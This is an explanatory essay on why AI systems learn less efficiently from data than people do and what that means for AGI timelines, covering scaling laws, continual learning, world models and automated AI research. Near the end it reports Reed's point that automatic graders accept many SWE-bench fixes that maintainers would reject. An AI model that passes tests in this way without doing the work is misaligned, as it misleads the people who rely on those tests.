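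Byrnes was less sure that AI needs new ideas to meet a lower standard. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had given a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second for an AI that could pass a particular test of human parity. Byrnes thought something like today's language models, but larger and with a few additions, might pass that test by brute force, though he doubted that it could do original science at von Neumann's level.

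Yarrow Bouchard starts from the same gap and concludes that AGI is far off. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (late 2025), Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. One example is AlphaStar, which Bouchard says had 60,000 years of self-play. Bouchard deliberately overestimates a professional StarCraft player's practice at 23 years, assuming sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35. On these figures, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice. With the lower estimate of 13,300 years for AlphaStar's league, the ratio is still about 580.

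Bouchard considers the ability to adapt a skill part of having it. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the same few hundred opponents kept playing it and learned how to beat it. AlphaStar couldn't learn from them because its weights were fixed. Bouchard expects a machine to have the advantage in five games played in one sitting, but a person to have it in a hundred games played over a month.

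Even if this is right about what current systems lack, the forecast is justified only if there is reason to think nobody will supply it by 2032. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, also by Bouchard, lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It concedes that the time to solve each one is hard to predict, which makes odds of less than one in a thousand difficult to justify. New methods can also spread quickly. For example, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards became a central part of training frontier models in about a year.

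Byrnes and Bouchard could both be right that current systems lack a fundamental ingredient. An algorithm that needs little computing power to run can still take decades to discover. But if Byrnes is right that enough chips already exist, AGI could follow soon after the discovery, and Bouchard's forecast would hold only if the discovery comes late.

### Models that stop learning

Sutton and Javed's more specific complaint is that language models stop learning before people start using them. Developers freeze a model's weights after training, so a conversation gives the model more text to work with but doesn't change the weights. In their August 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton described continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience after deployment, as almost the most important step in his research plan because it would make the other steps possible.

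The argument rests on the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) gives a more exact version, that for many problems an agent couldn't represent the best way to act even with infinite data. This directly challenges brute force, since extra experience doesn't help a learner that has no room to store the answer. Such a learner has to settle for a rough approximation that suits its current surroundings, and change it when they change. Javed's example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk by watching their feet.

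The big world hypothesis rules out a perfect frozen model, but people are also tiny compared with the world and don't act perfectly. Whether a frozen model is good enough depends on how fast its part of the world changes and how often the developer retrains it. Javed accepts that some products already learn from use. Cursor, a coding tool, pools data from many users to update its autocomplete model. Javed objects that he would want to teach his own copy something specific, without competing with 100,000 other people over what it learns.

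The obvious way for a network to learn from experience is to adjust its weights after each new experience. With current methods, this damages what the network already knows, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. The same weights store many pieces of knowledge, so a change made to fit one example can damage the others. Cursor avoids this by updating on large batches from many users, but one person's experience doesn't come in large batches.

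Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable". He would have the system learn a separate step size for each weight, which determines how far that weight moves in an update. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the random variety that a network starts with. He and his colleagues published a method for this, called continual backprop, in *Nature*.

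Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than add all this to an existing one. The two hope to have the pieces working together within a couple of years, so at the end of 2026 the proposed method is still a research plan. Javed says large AI companies won't try it because their results would get worse before they got better. If he is right, the lack of a better learner on the market is weaker evidence than Byrnes supposes.

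Sutton and Javed also reject synthetic data, which is training material generated by a program. Sutton calls it "a big mistake" because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one and cannot capture what is going on in another person's mind, or exactly how a particular robot's motors will wear. Javed adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data is worth having, and asks who would produce it if the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. When the interviewer Sonya Huang pointed to self-driving companies that train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that large teams had to build those simulators and correct them after testing them against real roads. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

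The published evidence on synthetic data is mixed. The Next Web cites a 2024 study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models degrade when trained repeatedly on their own output. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when it accumulates alongside human data. Feng and colleagues found that small models' grasp of meaning and world knowledge improved more with extra synthetic dialogues than with extra recordings of real families. However, GPT-4 wrote those dialogues, and it had learned from a vast amount of human text.

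The objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Sutton himself sets games and mathematics apart because their rules are given. He thinks the field still lacks systems that can learn such rules and plan with them.

Patel replies in *Thoughts on Sutton* that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. If so, developers could add continual learning to language models without having to start again.

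### Whether a slow learner can still get there

Showing that a system learns inefficiently doesn't prove that it can't reach general intelligence. Two people argued over this step in a forum discussion about when AGI will arrive. One saw no reason why a less efficient learner couldn't do everything people do, given a feasible amount of brute force. The other, who expected AGI to take longer, replied that poor sample efficiency could matter in two ways. It might just mean that the system needs more training, which a developer with enough chips can provide. Or it might mean that the system lacks an ability people have. Whatever allows people to learn from a few examples may also allow them to form new concepts, and a machine that lacks it won't gain it from more training. The second person believed the latter explanation.

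The sceptic also said the position would be silly if language models were producing lots of new and useful insights while still learning inefficiently. Bouchard's claim in late 2025 that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or technical field is now out of date, because AI systems proved long-standing mathematical conjectures in 2026. The symptom explanation looks much less plausible for mathematics than it did a year earlier, though it could still hold for work where feedback is slow or ambiguous. The sceptic had expected AI to spread slowly from short, common tasks with clear feedback to long, unusual ones with unclear feedback, and brute force to speed this up only a little. Famous conjectures are long and unusual problems, but a program can check a proof, so clear feedback may matter more than whether a task is short or common.

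Even the sceptic didn't treat the need for large amounts of data as strong evidence that AGI is far away. The other participant pointed out that learning methods have repeatedly produced structure more complex than their designers understood, which makes it hard to say how much better a learning method would have to be.

Bouchard treats fast learning as a requirement for general intelligence, so a slow learner doesn't qualify, however much work it can do. To show that a slow learner can't be transformative either, one has to show that a large share of valuable work depends on adapting to new situations from very little data. Bouchard thinks nearly all occupations involve constant change of this kind.

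But a machine can sometimes adapt quickly without learning efficiently. OpenAI Five could have played about 7,500 years of Dota in the month that Bouchard gives the human player to work out a machine's habits. A developer who kept retraining it between matches might well have kept up with the player. That much practice is possible because the game runs on a computer. A therapist with a new client, or a negotiator meeting someone for the first time, has no simulator of that person to practise on. A machine in their place would have to learn from about as few meetings as they do.

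## The case that the gap can be closed with scale and prior learning

Samuel Knoche, Byrnes's opponent in the debate about learning to drive, argues in his June 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons between people and machines. These comparisons usually leave out earlier learning. A therapist, for example, can learn about a new client only by meeting them, but already knows a great deal about people before the first meeting.

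His explanation has several parts, whose importance varies from case to case. People begin a new task with knowledge that an untrained network lacks. Their brains seem to be much larger than any network in use, and probably rehearse events in imagination. Developers have also had little reason to economise on data, because collecting more text has usually been cheaper than making better use of what they had.

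Knoche thinks researchers already have a rough idea of the remedies, but most of them require more computation for each piece of real experience. He therefore disagrees with Byrnes and Bouchard. He doubts anyone could train an AGI with less than a thousand times the compute of the best consumer graphics card, and he sees no reason to think AGI requires a wholly new kind of algorithm.

### What people bring to a new game

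In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much prior knowledge helps people play video games. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, collects a key and reaches a door. They did not tell players the goal. They then made other versions, most of which had the same layout and solution but hid some kind of familiar cue. A different group of 120 people played each version.

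| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background textures hide the platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects look misleading, such as coins in place of monsters | 6.1 minutes |
| Textures hide the platforms and ladders, and no two look alike | 7.6 minutes |
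| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues above are missing at once | 20 minutes |

In the hardest version, players died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original. They wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average finishing time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, since it leaves out the people who gave up.

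Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for any agent they had. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the agent, which had never relied on those cues. But making similar things look different roughly doubled the practice it needed. The researchers attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image.

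This supports Knoche's complaint that a person and an untrained network are not really playing the same game. But it explains only part of the gap. In a preliminary test with a simple game, people needed about 3,000 key presses to finish, or 6,500 when the researchers disguised the objects. The agent needed about 4 million either way, so the disguise cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. An elevenfold slowdown, as in the full game, would still have left people with a more than hundredfold advantage.

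The remaining advantage might come from a better learning algorithm, or from knowledge that the disguises didn't remove. Players of the hardest version still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even they struggled to finish the game, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

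One reader of Knoche's essay mentioned a system with hand-written concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, which learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people do. Byrnes replied that this wasn't a deep learning system, so it is no evidence about what deep learning can do. The system's performance does suggest that the right starting knowledge can remove most of the gap in simple games, although its learning method also differed from deep learning.

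Prior knowledge can also mislead. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. All thirty players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Evolution and the senses

Patel argues that evolution can't have given people anything like a pretrained model, because the genome is too small to hold one. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. The genome would actually fit in about 750 megabytes, because it has about 3 billion base pairs and each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record. Patel thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, but that each person still has to acquire the knowledge itself during their lifetime.

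Knoche accepts much of this. He argues that answering "evolution" only moves the question back a step unless one can say what the genome contributes. But a short contribution can still be valuable. A programmer can specify a convolutional network in a few lines, and it seems to have cut the practice the agent needed in the game experiment by about half.

One candidate is a better rule for adjusting the weights of the connections between neurons. Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Brains almost certainly do something else, but Knoche points out that the biologically plausible alternatives do not beat backpropagation on the hardware AI companies use. Researchers have spent over a decade looking for a better method than Adam, a standard way of updating weights, and have found only modest improvements. This is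 decent evidence that small changes to current methods won't close the gap, but weaker evidence about methods that nobody has thought of.

Inborn rewards such as hunger, pain, social approval and curiosity are another candidate. Agent57, a system that rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make many correct moves before scoring any points. Curiosity may be simple enough for programmers to write by hand. Knoche expects other drives to be harder to reproduce, because evolution shaped them over hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as a single rollout. Developers would probably have to use compute to find substitutes for them.

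The other possible source of knowledge is the senses. A child hears far fewer words than a language model reads, but also sees, touches and moves. Knoche estimates how much information reaches a child's brain through the eyes by the age of 12:

1. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, which carry about 10 bits a second each.
2. The two eyes see mostly the same things, so he multiplies by 1.2 instead of 2. This gives 12 million bits a second.
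3. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds in twelve years, so the total is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes.
4. A large text collection has about 40 trillion tokens. At roughly 4 bits of information per token, it contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

By these figures, the child receives 15 times as much information as the language model. The ratio falls to about 4 if the text is measured by the disk space it takes up. Neither ratio accounts for how repetitive vision is over minutes and hours. A child who looks at the same bedroom wall every night learns very little from most of that information.

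Patel reaches a very different total. He thinks all the sensory information a person receives before adulthood is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, about a thousand times less than the training data of frontier models. If it is 100 billion, one token corresponds to at least 24,000 bits from the retina. There is no agreed way to convert seconds of vision into words, so the claim that children get more data than language models is hard to test.

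Blind and deaf people provide better evidence. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain. But people born blind, and even people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't directly require the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who use sign language and reading take in far fewer than the 200 million tokens of language he attributes to a typical childhood.

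This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks people are intelligent because of the quantity of their visual data. It is weaker against Knoche's other point, that children learn most words as labels for things they already know. A blind child can learn what a cup is by holding one, while a model trained only on text has to work it out from how people write about cups. Knoche also thinks the other senses together might carry about as much information as vision, in which case blindness would remove only half the total. Byrnes thinks anyone who counts a child's vision should also count the images that AI models train on.

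### How much data a larger model saves

Larger models usually need less data to reach the same level of performance. Knoche puts the human brain at about 150 trillion synapses and cites a rumoured figure of about 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, one of the largest AI models. If a synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 15 times larger. A synapse might be equivalent to more or less than one parameter, but we can estimate how much size could help without settling this.

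In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a larger model that the team went on to train using what they had found:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second and third terms are penalties for having too few parameters and too little data, respectively.

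Suppose a developer has split a fixed compute budget between parameters and data in the best possible way. The following steps give the amount of data that unlimited parameters would save at the same loss:

1. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so at a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger must train on about 1% less data.
2. At the best split, a small move in either direction makes no difference to the loss. This requires *a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ.
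3. The size penalty is therefore *b*/*a* times the data penalty, and the two add up to (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ.
4. With unlimited parameters, the size penalty disappears. The data penalty can then rise by a factor of (1 + *b*/*a*) before the loss gets worse.
5. Because the data penalty is *B*/*D*ᵇ, it rises by that factor when the amount of data falls by a factor of (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*).

With the original exponents, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, the model needs about 8.5 times less data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fit was faulty because the fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, the model needs about 7 times less data. A model with 15 times as many parameters, roughly the size of Knoche's brain, would need about 4 times less data.

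Patel does a version of this calculation and gets a factor of about 10. He says people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than these models, so a difference in size can't explain the gap. He concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The argument is powerful because it holds regardless of how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to.

He also says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. That is true of *A*, *B* and *E*, which drop out of the calculation, but the exponents matter a lot. If both were 0.1, unlimited parameters would cut the data requirement about a thousandfold. No exponents measured in these studies give a saving close to that. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted a more accurate law to two large sets of training runs. It raises the sum of the two penalties to a further power,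 so the benefit of more data depends on model size, and vice versa. Two models still have the same loss only if their penalties have the same sum, so the formula for the saving doesn't change. With the new exponents, unlimited parameters would cut the data requirement by a factor of between 2.6 and 8.6.

The calculation assumes that the developer started from the best split, but developers often choose smaller models because they are cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that some models train on 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 at the best split. Such a model is a hundred times too small for its data, and its size penalty is about five times its data penalty. With the corrected exponents, a model with unlimited parameters could reach the same loss with about 1/150 of the data.

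This matters most for self-driving cars. The computer in a Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, which Knoche says can hold about 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. He thinks the companies have had to make up for small networks by training them on enormous amounts of driving. A law fitted to text can't be used to calculate how many miles a larger network would save, but it suggests that comparisons based on driving exaggerate the gap between human and machine learning.

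### What the formula leaves out

Extrapolating to unlimited parameters takes the law far beyond the experiments behind it. With 150 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens, a brain has 750,000 synapses per token of language. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula worked badly for the five models with the least data for their size, all of which had more than 2.5 parameters per token. Some of these did much worse than models trained with similar compute, and the researchers left them out of their main fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the law's advice on splitting compute between model size and data is robust, but following that advice never means training a huge model on very little data. If the five models are typical of those trained on little data for their size, making a model larger in the ordinary way would save even less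 data than the formula suggests.

A more basic problem is that loss measures only how well a system predicts text. According to Knoche, even the language models of 2022 were better than people at predicting the next token. A person could read for a lifetime without reaching the loss of a frontier model. Patel's factor of 10 compares two models with equal loss, while his factor of thousands to millions compares people and models with very different losses but roughly similar practical skills. His calculation is good evidence that larger text predictors will still need a lot of training text, but it can't show how much text a system would need to learn a particular skill.

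The law also covers only one family of networks and one way of training them. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that the brain might get its efficiency from being vastly oversized and learning in a different way. Gwern proposes training a huge network on a small, varied and carefully filtered collection of data, with very large changes to its weights at each step. The network would perform badly for most of its training and memorise little, but it might eventually find a solution that generalises the way people do. Gwern considers the idea "unlikely" to be right, but if it were, people could be on a different curve, as Patel says, and the brain's size could still be a large part of the reason.

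Byrnes agrees that the picture of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent, but he doesn't believe it. Brains keep learning throughout life and plan using a model of the world. He thinks they never learn by pure imitation, as a language model does in pretraining, and the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. Knoche also thinks some new ideas will be needed, but unlike Byrnes, he expects them to require more compute, not less.

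### Getting more from the same text

The Chinchilla law treats every token as new, but a developer can train on the same text repeatedly. Knoche notes that training on a text for up to four passes is nearly as useful as training on an equal number of new tokens. Beyond that, the model increasingly memorises the text. Kim and colleagues looked for ways round this, assuming that compute will keep growing much faster than the supply of text. They estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3%.

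The researchers gave their models 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate of what a person takes in by adulthood. With standard methods, the models got worse if they were too large or repeated the text too often. The researchers then strengthened weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's weights small and so makes memorising harder. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With this change, performance kept improving as the models got larger, and the best single model did as well as the standard method would have done with 2.1 times as much text.

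Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped more. Using five models helped as much as having 3.75 times the data. Kim and colleagues estimated a maximum of 5.2 times by extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing power, but they trained one small model on the output of eight and kept 83% of the benefit. They expect similar gains with larger collections of text, though the largest they tested had only 1.6 billion tokens.

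In a separate test, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Eight copies working together, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of the gain had little to do with extra compute, since updating the model on smaller batches was enough to raise its average from 30.6% to 34.5%.

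Other researchers have found similar savings. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained models on copies of each passage with random words hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times the data. *q0* (2026) describes results from Slowrun, a competition to train the best model on 100 million tokens with no limit on compute. Slowrun's starting method already performs as well as a reference method with a billion tokens. Such savings depend heavily on how well the reference method uses scarce data, so one can't simply multiply them together.

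All of these experiments are small, and their data savings range from 1.3 to 17.5 times, while the gap in language is 50,000 times or more. They show that current methods waste data, but not that known methods can learn from as little data as people do.

Another approach is to generate new text from the old. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a technique called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, meant for a developer who has a fixed collection of documents. It has three steps:

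1. A program finds pairs of documents in the collection that are about similar things.
2. A model learns to write one document of each pair after reading the other.
3. The model applies this skill to the whole collection, and the developer adds the new documents to the training data.

To write the second document, the model has to work out what the first is about and then approach the subject from another angle. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, so it doesn't directly teach connections between them. Knoche reports that models with 3 and 6 billion parameters did better with this technique than with repeated text. They gained up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text. The model doesn't need a stronger model to learn from, but the developer must pay for the searching, the extra training and the writing.

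Knoche thought he had found a technique that saved both data and compute. A model first trains on grids of symbols that change from one step to the next, before it sees any ordinary text. Each grid follows its own hidden rule, which the model has to work out to predict what comes next. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, training on about 160 million tokens of this grid data made the model up to 6% better at predicting text afterwards, as measured by perplexity. It helped more than training on ten times as much extra web text.

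Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated the experiment and at first got a similar improvement of 5.4%. When they changed the random starting values of the network's weights, both methods improved, but ordinary training improved more, and the advantage of the grids disappeared. With total compute fixed, spending some of it on grids or other artificial data never led to better predictions than spending it all on ordinary text, even when that text was the same 100 million tokens over and over.

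The artificial data did help when it came with extra compute of its own, but only if ordinary text was very scarce. It helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens, but no longer did by a billion. The models also forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once they moved on to text. The results from Stern and colleagues therefore rule out Knoche's best example of an improvement that needs no extra compute. But they fit his broader claim that developers usually have to use more compute to gain data efficiency.

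### Practice inside a learned simulator

People can think through what might happen before they act, and may also learn by going over events later. Model-based reinforcement learning lets machines do something similar. The system learns a world model from real experience and then uses it to plan or practise, so it can learn a great deal from one real attempt. Knoche thinks this is one of the main things missing from language model training.

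EfficientZero V2, a system that learns to play games in this way, works as follows:

1. It learns to predict what each action will lead to and how much reward will follow.
2. Before each move, it picks several possible actions, simulates their consequences, and spends more of its simulations on the ones that look promising.
3. It returns to old experience with its latest model and draws new lessons from it.

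Knoche reports that the system played each of 26 Atari games for only about two hours, or 400,000 frames. Its median score was 1.29 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark scores 1. The best system in Irpan's 2018 essay needed about 18 million frames, 45 times as many, to reach a human-level median score. The comparison is rough because Irpan's figure covers 57 games, but the improvement is far larger than any that researchers have achieved by repeating text.

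The results were very uneven. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games, sometimes by a lot, as at Asterix, where it scored 62,000 against 8,500 for people. But it scored only 100 at Private Eye, where people score about 70,000, and 2,000 at Seaquest, where they score 42,000. On nine games, people beat every deep reinforcement learning system in the comparison. Many of these games involve long searches or long waits for reward. Knoche thinks people do better at them because they can guess what the objects are for, as in the game with the key and the door. A world model learned in two hours doesn't have that kind of knowledge.

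Dreamer 4 applied the method to Minecraft, an open-world game of exploring and building. It learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised entirely inside its own simulation. It became the first system to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of correct decisions, without playing the real game during training. According to Knoche, it did far better than earlier systems that had imitated people from a hundred times as much data. It also learned most of what it could about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses. This suggests that a system could learn how the world behaves mostly from ordinary video, and use a small amount of labelled data to connect that knowledge with its own actions.

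Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice. He says he would be interested if someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 games with a real chess program to learn the rules and could simulate the rest of its roughly 40 million games internally. But he would still consider the 40 million a very important fact about how AlphaZero learns. People don't play millions of games in their heads. When they imagine a game or remember yesterday, they mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings, so imagination takes up time they could have spent on real experience.

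A reader suggested that the brain might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real life, which would make people more like EfficientZero V2 than they seem. Knoche points to evidence that the brain replays earlier experience. Byrnes doesn't find very fast unconscious simulation plausible. If Byrnes is right, EfficientZero V2 has not matched human learning, because it still does most of its practice in simulation.

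Still, a developer who wants a useful system may not care whether it learns the way people do. Real experience is often slow, expensive or dangerous to collect, while imagined experience requires only compute. Model-based learning therefore supports the brute-force view, because it lets developers use compute to extend a small amount of real experience, at least where the system can learn an accurate enough simulation.

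Self-driving companies already train with world models. Knoche says that Waymo trains its driving system on billions of simulated miles, using a learned simulator that produces realistic camera and laser readings, and that Tesla trains inside a simulator made from its customers' video. The lack of a world model therefore can't explain why self-driving cars need so much data, so he blames the size of the network in the car.

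Language models mostly practise in real environments instead. One reader of the essay pointed out that running code is cheaper and more accurate than having a large network predict the result. A learned simulator would be more useful for work where real attempts are expensive and a program can't check the result. Knoche says developers have used narrow ones, for example to simulate patients for a medical system or customers for an assistant. Nobody has yet demonstrated one that covers as wide a range of situations as a language model. A machine therapist could practise on simulated clients before meeting a real one, but only if the simulator had already learned how people respond to therapy.

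## The case that compute first automates AI research

Developers don't yet know how to make an AI therapist that learns from a few real sessions. Forethought, a research group, thinks AI systems can help them work it out. Today's inefficient training would only have to make those systems good at AI research, and they would then find a more efficient way of learning.

More compute alone would be enough to automate AI research, a job where the developer owns the workplace, keeps the records and can run as many experiments as its chips allow. Automating most other work would require new algorithms that close the data gap, which the automated research would produce. Someone can therefore agree with Byrnes and Sutton that current systems learn badly and still expect current methods to lead to transformative AI.

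### Three phases and what could hold them up

In the first phase, which Forethought calls scaling, developers carry on much as they do now until a company could make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. People and AI are good at different things, so at that point the two together might make ten times as much progress as people alone. The next phase is a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software very rapidly inside data centres while the stock of chips grows slowly. In the last phase, broad deployment, AI learns thousands of specific jobs from data about them.

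A shortage of data could delay any phase, and Forethought distinguishes three kinds. A developer can lack quantity (more of what it already has), quality (better examples of the same skills), or coverage (examples of skills missing from its data). For example, a thousand finished financial models don't cover the steps an analyst took to build one.

Developers have plenty of code, but few records of researchers deciding which experiments are worth running. Forethought thinks this shortage could seriously delay the scaling phase. If reinforcement learning keeps producing narrow skills, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for almost every part of the job. Like the brute-force view, the two-step view therefore depends on separate skills combining into a broader ability, but only within one occupation.

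Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much during an intelligence explosion. Better software, by definition, achieves the same capability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Forethought is more concerned about the data's coverage and quality.

### The paradigm tax

Language models can work with the Transformer, the network design they are built on, largely because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. The original paper alone would not have been enough. If an AI system invents a successor to the Transformer, no comparable body of writing will exist. A human researcher could read a short description and start working with the idea, but a system that learns poorly from a few examples could not. AI might therefore fall behind people at using the techniques it invents, even while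 matching them on techniques that people developed.

Forethought calls the work needed to overcome this the *paradigm tax*. Developers can do this work by generating a large and varied set of examples that use the new technique, or by improving how models learn from material in their input. They can also avoid it by skipping promising but unfamiliar techniques, but that slows progress too.

Developers have so far improved the quality of their data mostly by drawing on existing human skill. They filter out bad web pages, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples. The concern is that once AI is better than the best experts, nobody can supply better examples, and AI systems will have to use compute to construct them. Forethought thinks they can, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. It adds that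 data in many areas has been approaching expert quality for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect of running out of better human examples is probably small.

Forethought concludes that these obstacles will slow the explosion but won't stop it from accelerating, and that they probably won't make it take more than twice as long. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before.

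This depends on the handicap staying the same. If it compounds, so that the improvements take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. Progress still accelerates, but much less. If each improvement took only a fifth less time than the one before, at 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months without the handicap, the same compounding would lengthen them to 18, 22 and 26 months, and progress would slow down.

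The tax could grow, because later inventions will build on earlier ones that also lack a human literature. It could also shrink, because AI can learn more from a short description as it becomes more sample-efficient. Forethought expects the tax to disappear once AI can master ideas that are absent from human writing. If the tax stayed constant, progress could still accelerate, but only if it would have done so without the tax. Forethought also accepts that the dependence of many algorithmic gains on growing compute could very plausibly block the explosion.

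### From the data centre to other jobs

If AI researchers find an efficient learning method by practising on code and mathematics, it may not also work for sales or medicine, since trained networks often fail outside what they were trained on. Forethought replies that learning algorithms generalise much better than the networks they produce. AlphaZero used the same algorithm for every game, though it needed a new network for each. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use the same ability to learn string theory.

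At the end of the explosion, then, the AI might not know how to do most jobs, but it would learn them quickly from data. Forethought thinks developers could collect this data quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. But many companies would be reluctant to share what makes them competitive, and AI suppliers currently win customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought expects developers to pay very high prices for the data, or to train a separate AI that only the company providing it can use. It guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

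The examples show that a learning algorithm can work on problems very different from those it was developed for, but they are a selection of famous successes. Many techniques help on only one test. The benefit Knoche saw in symbol grids disappeared on closer testing.

An algorithm also works only on tasks that meet its requirements. AlphaZero could switch from chess to Go because both games have exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. GRPO requires a score for each attempt. An algorithm that AI systems develop on programming tasks might similarly rely on easy repetition and exact feedback, which a salesperson doesn't get. In response, Forethought proposes that developers test each candidate on very different digital tasks, such as online games and specialised accounting software, as well as a few real-world ones, and keep working until they find an algorithm that transfers well.

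### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that a laboratory could run such tests properly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks an AI that improves itself in isolation will get better at its developer's tests without becoming much better at anything outside the laboratory.

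Reed argues that models become good at what they have practised, which is why one can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. For most valuable skills, he says, AI companies have nothing for a model to practise on. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiating but few step-by-step records of negotiations and their outcomes. Programming is an exception because the code online is the work itself. In most other fields, Reed thinks, training a language model is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

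Sample efficiency can't make up for this, because a learner that gets a thousand times more from each example still learns nothing without examples. Reed doesn't expect simulation to solve the problem either, because success often depends on how customers or voters react to something new. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that people reveal their preferences only through the choices they make in a real market, so a simulator has nothing to copy until people have made those choices.

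This is a good objection to the idea that AI could leave the data centre already able to run a large company. It is weaker against Forethought's version, in which AI collects real data after the explosion. Once some of that data exists, sample efficiency matters a great deal, because an AI that needs to see ten negotiations can start work much sooner than one that needs a million. The two essays then differ mainly on speed. Forethought's estimate of four months looks weakest for work whose results take years to appear. For example, recording 1,000 investors for four months wouldn't show which of their five-year investments paid off.

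Reed's objection is stronger when he applies it to the search for a learning algorithm. He doesn't see how AI researchers could tell which of two continual learning algorithms is better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Tests can mislead even in programming. Reed says that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

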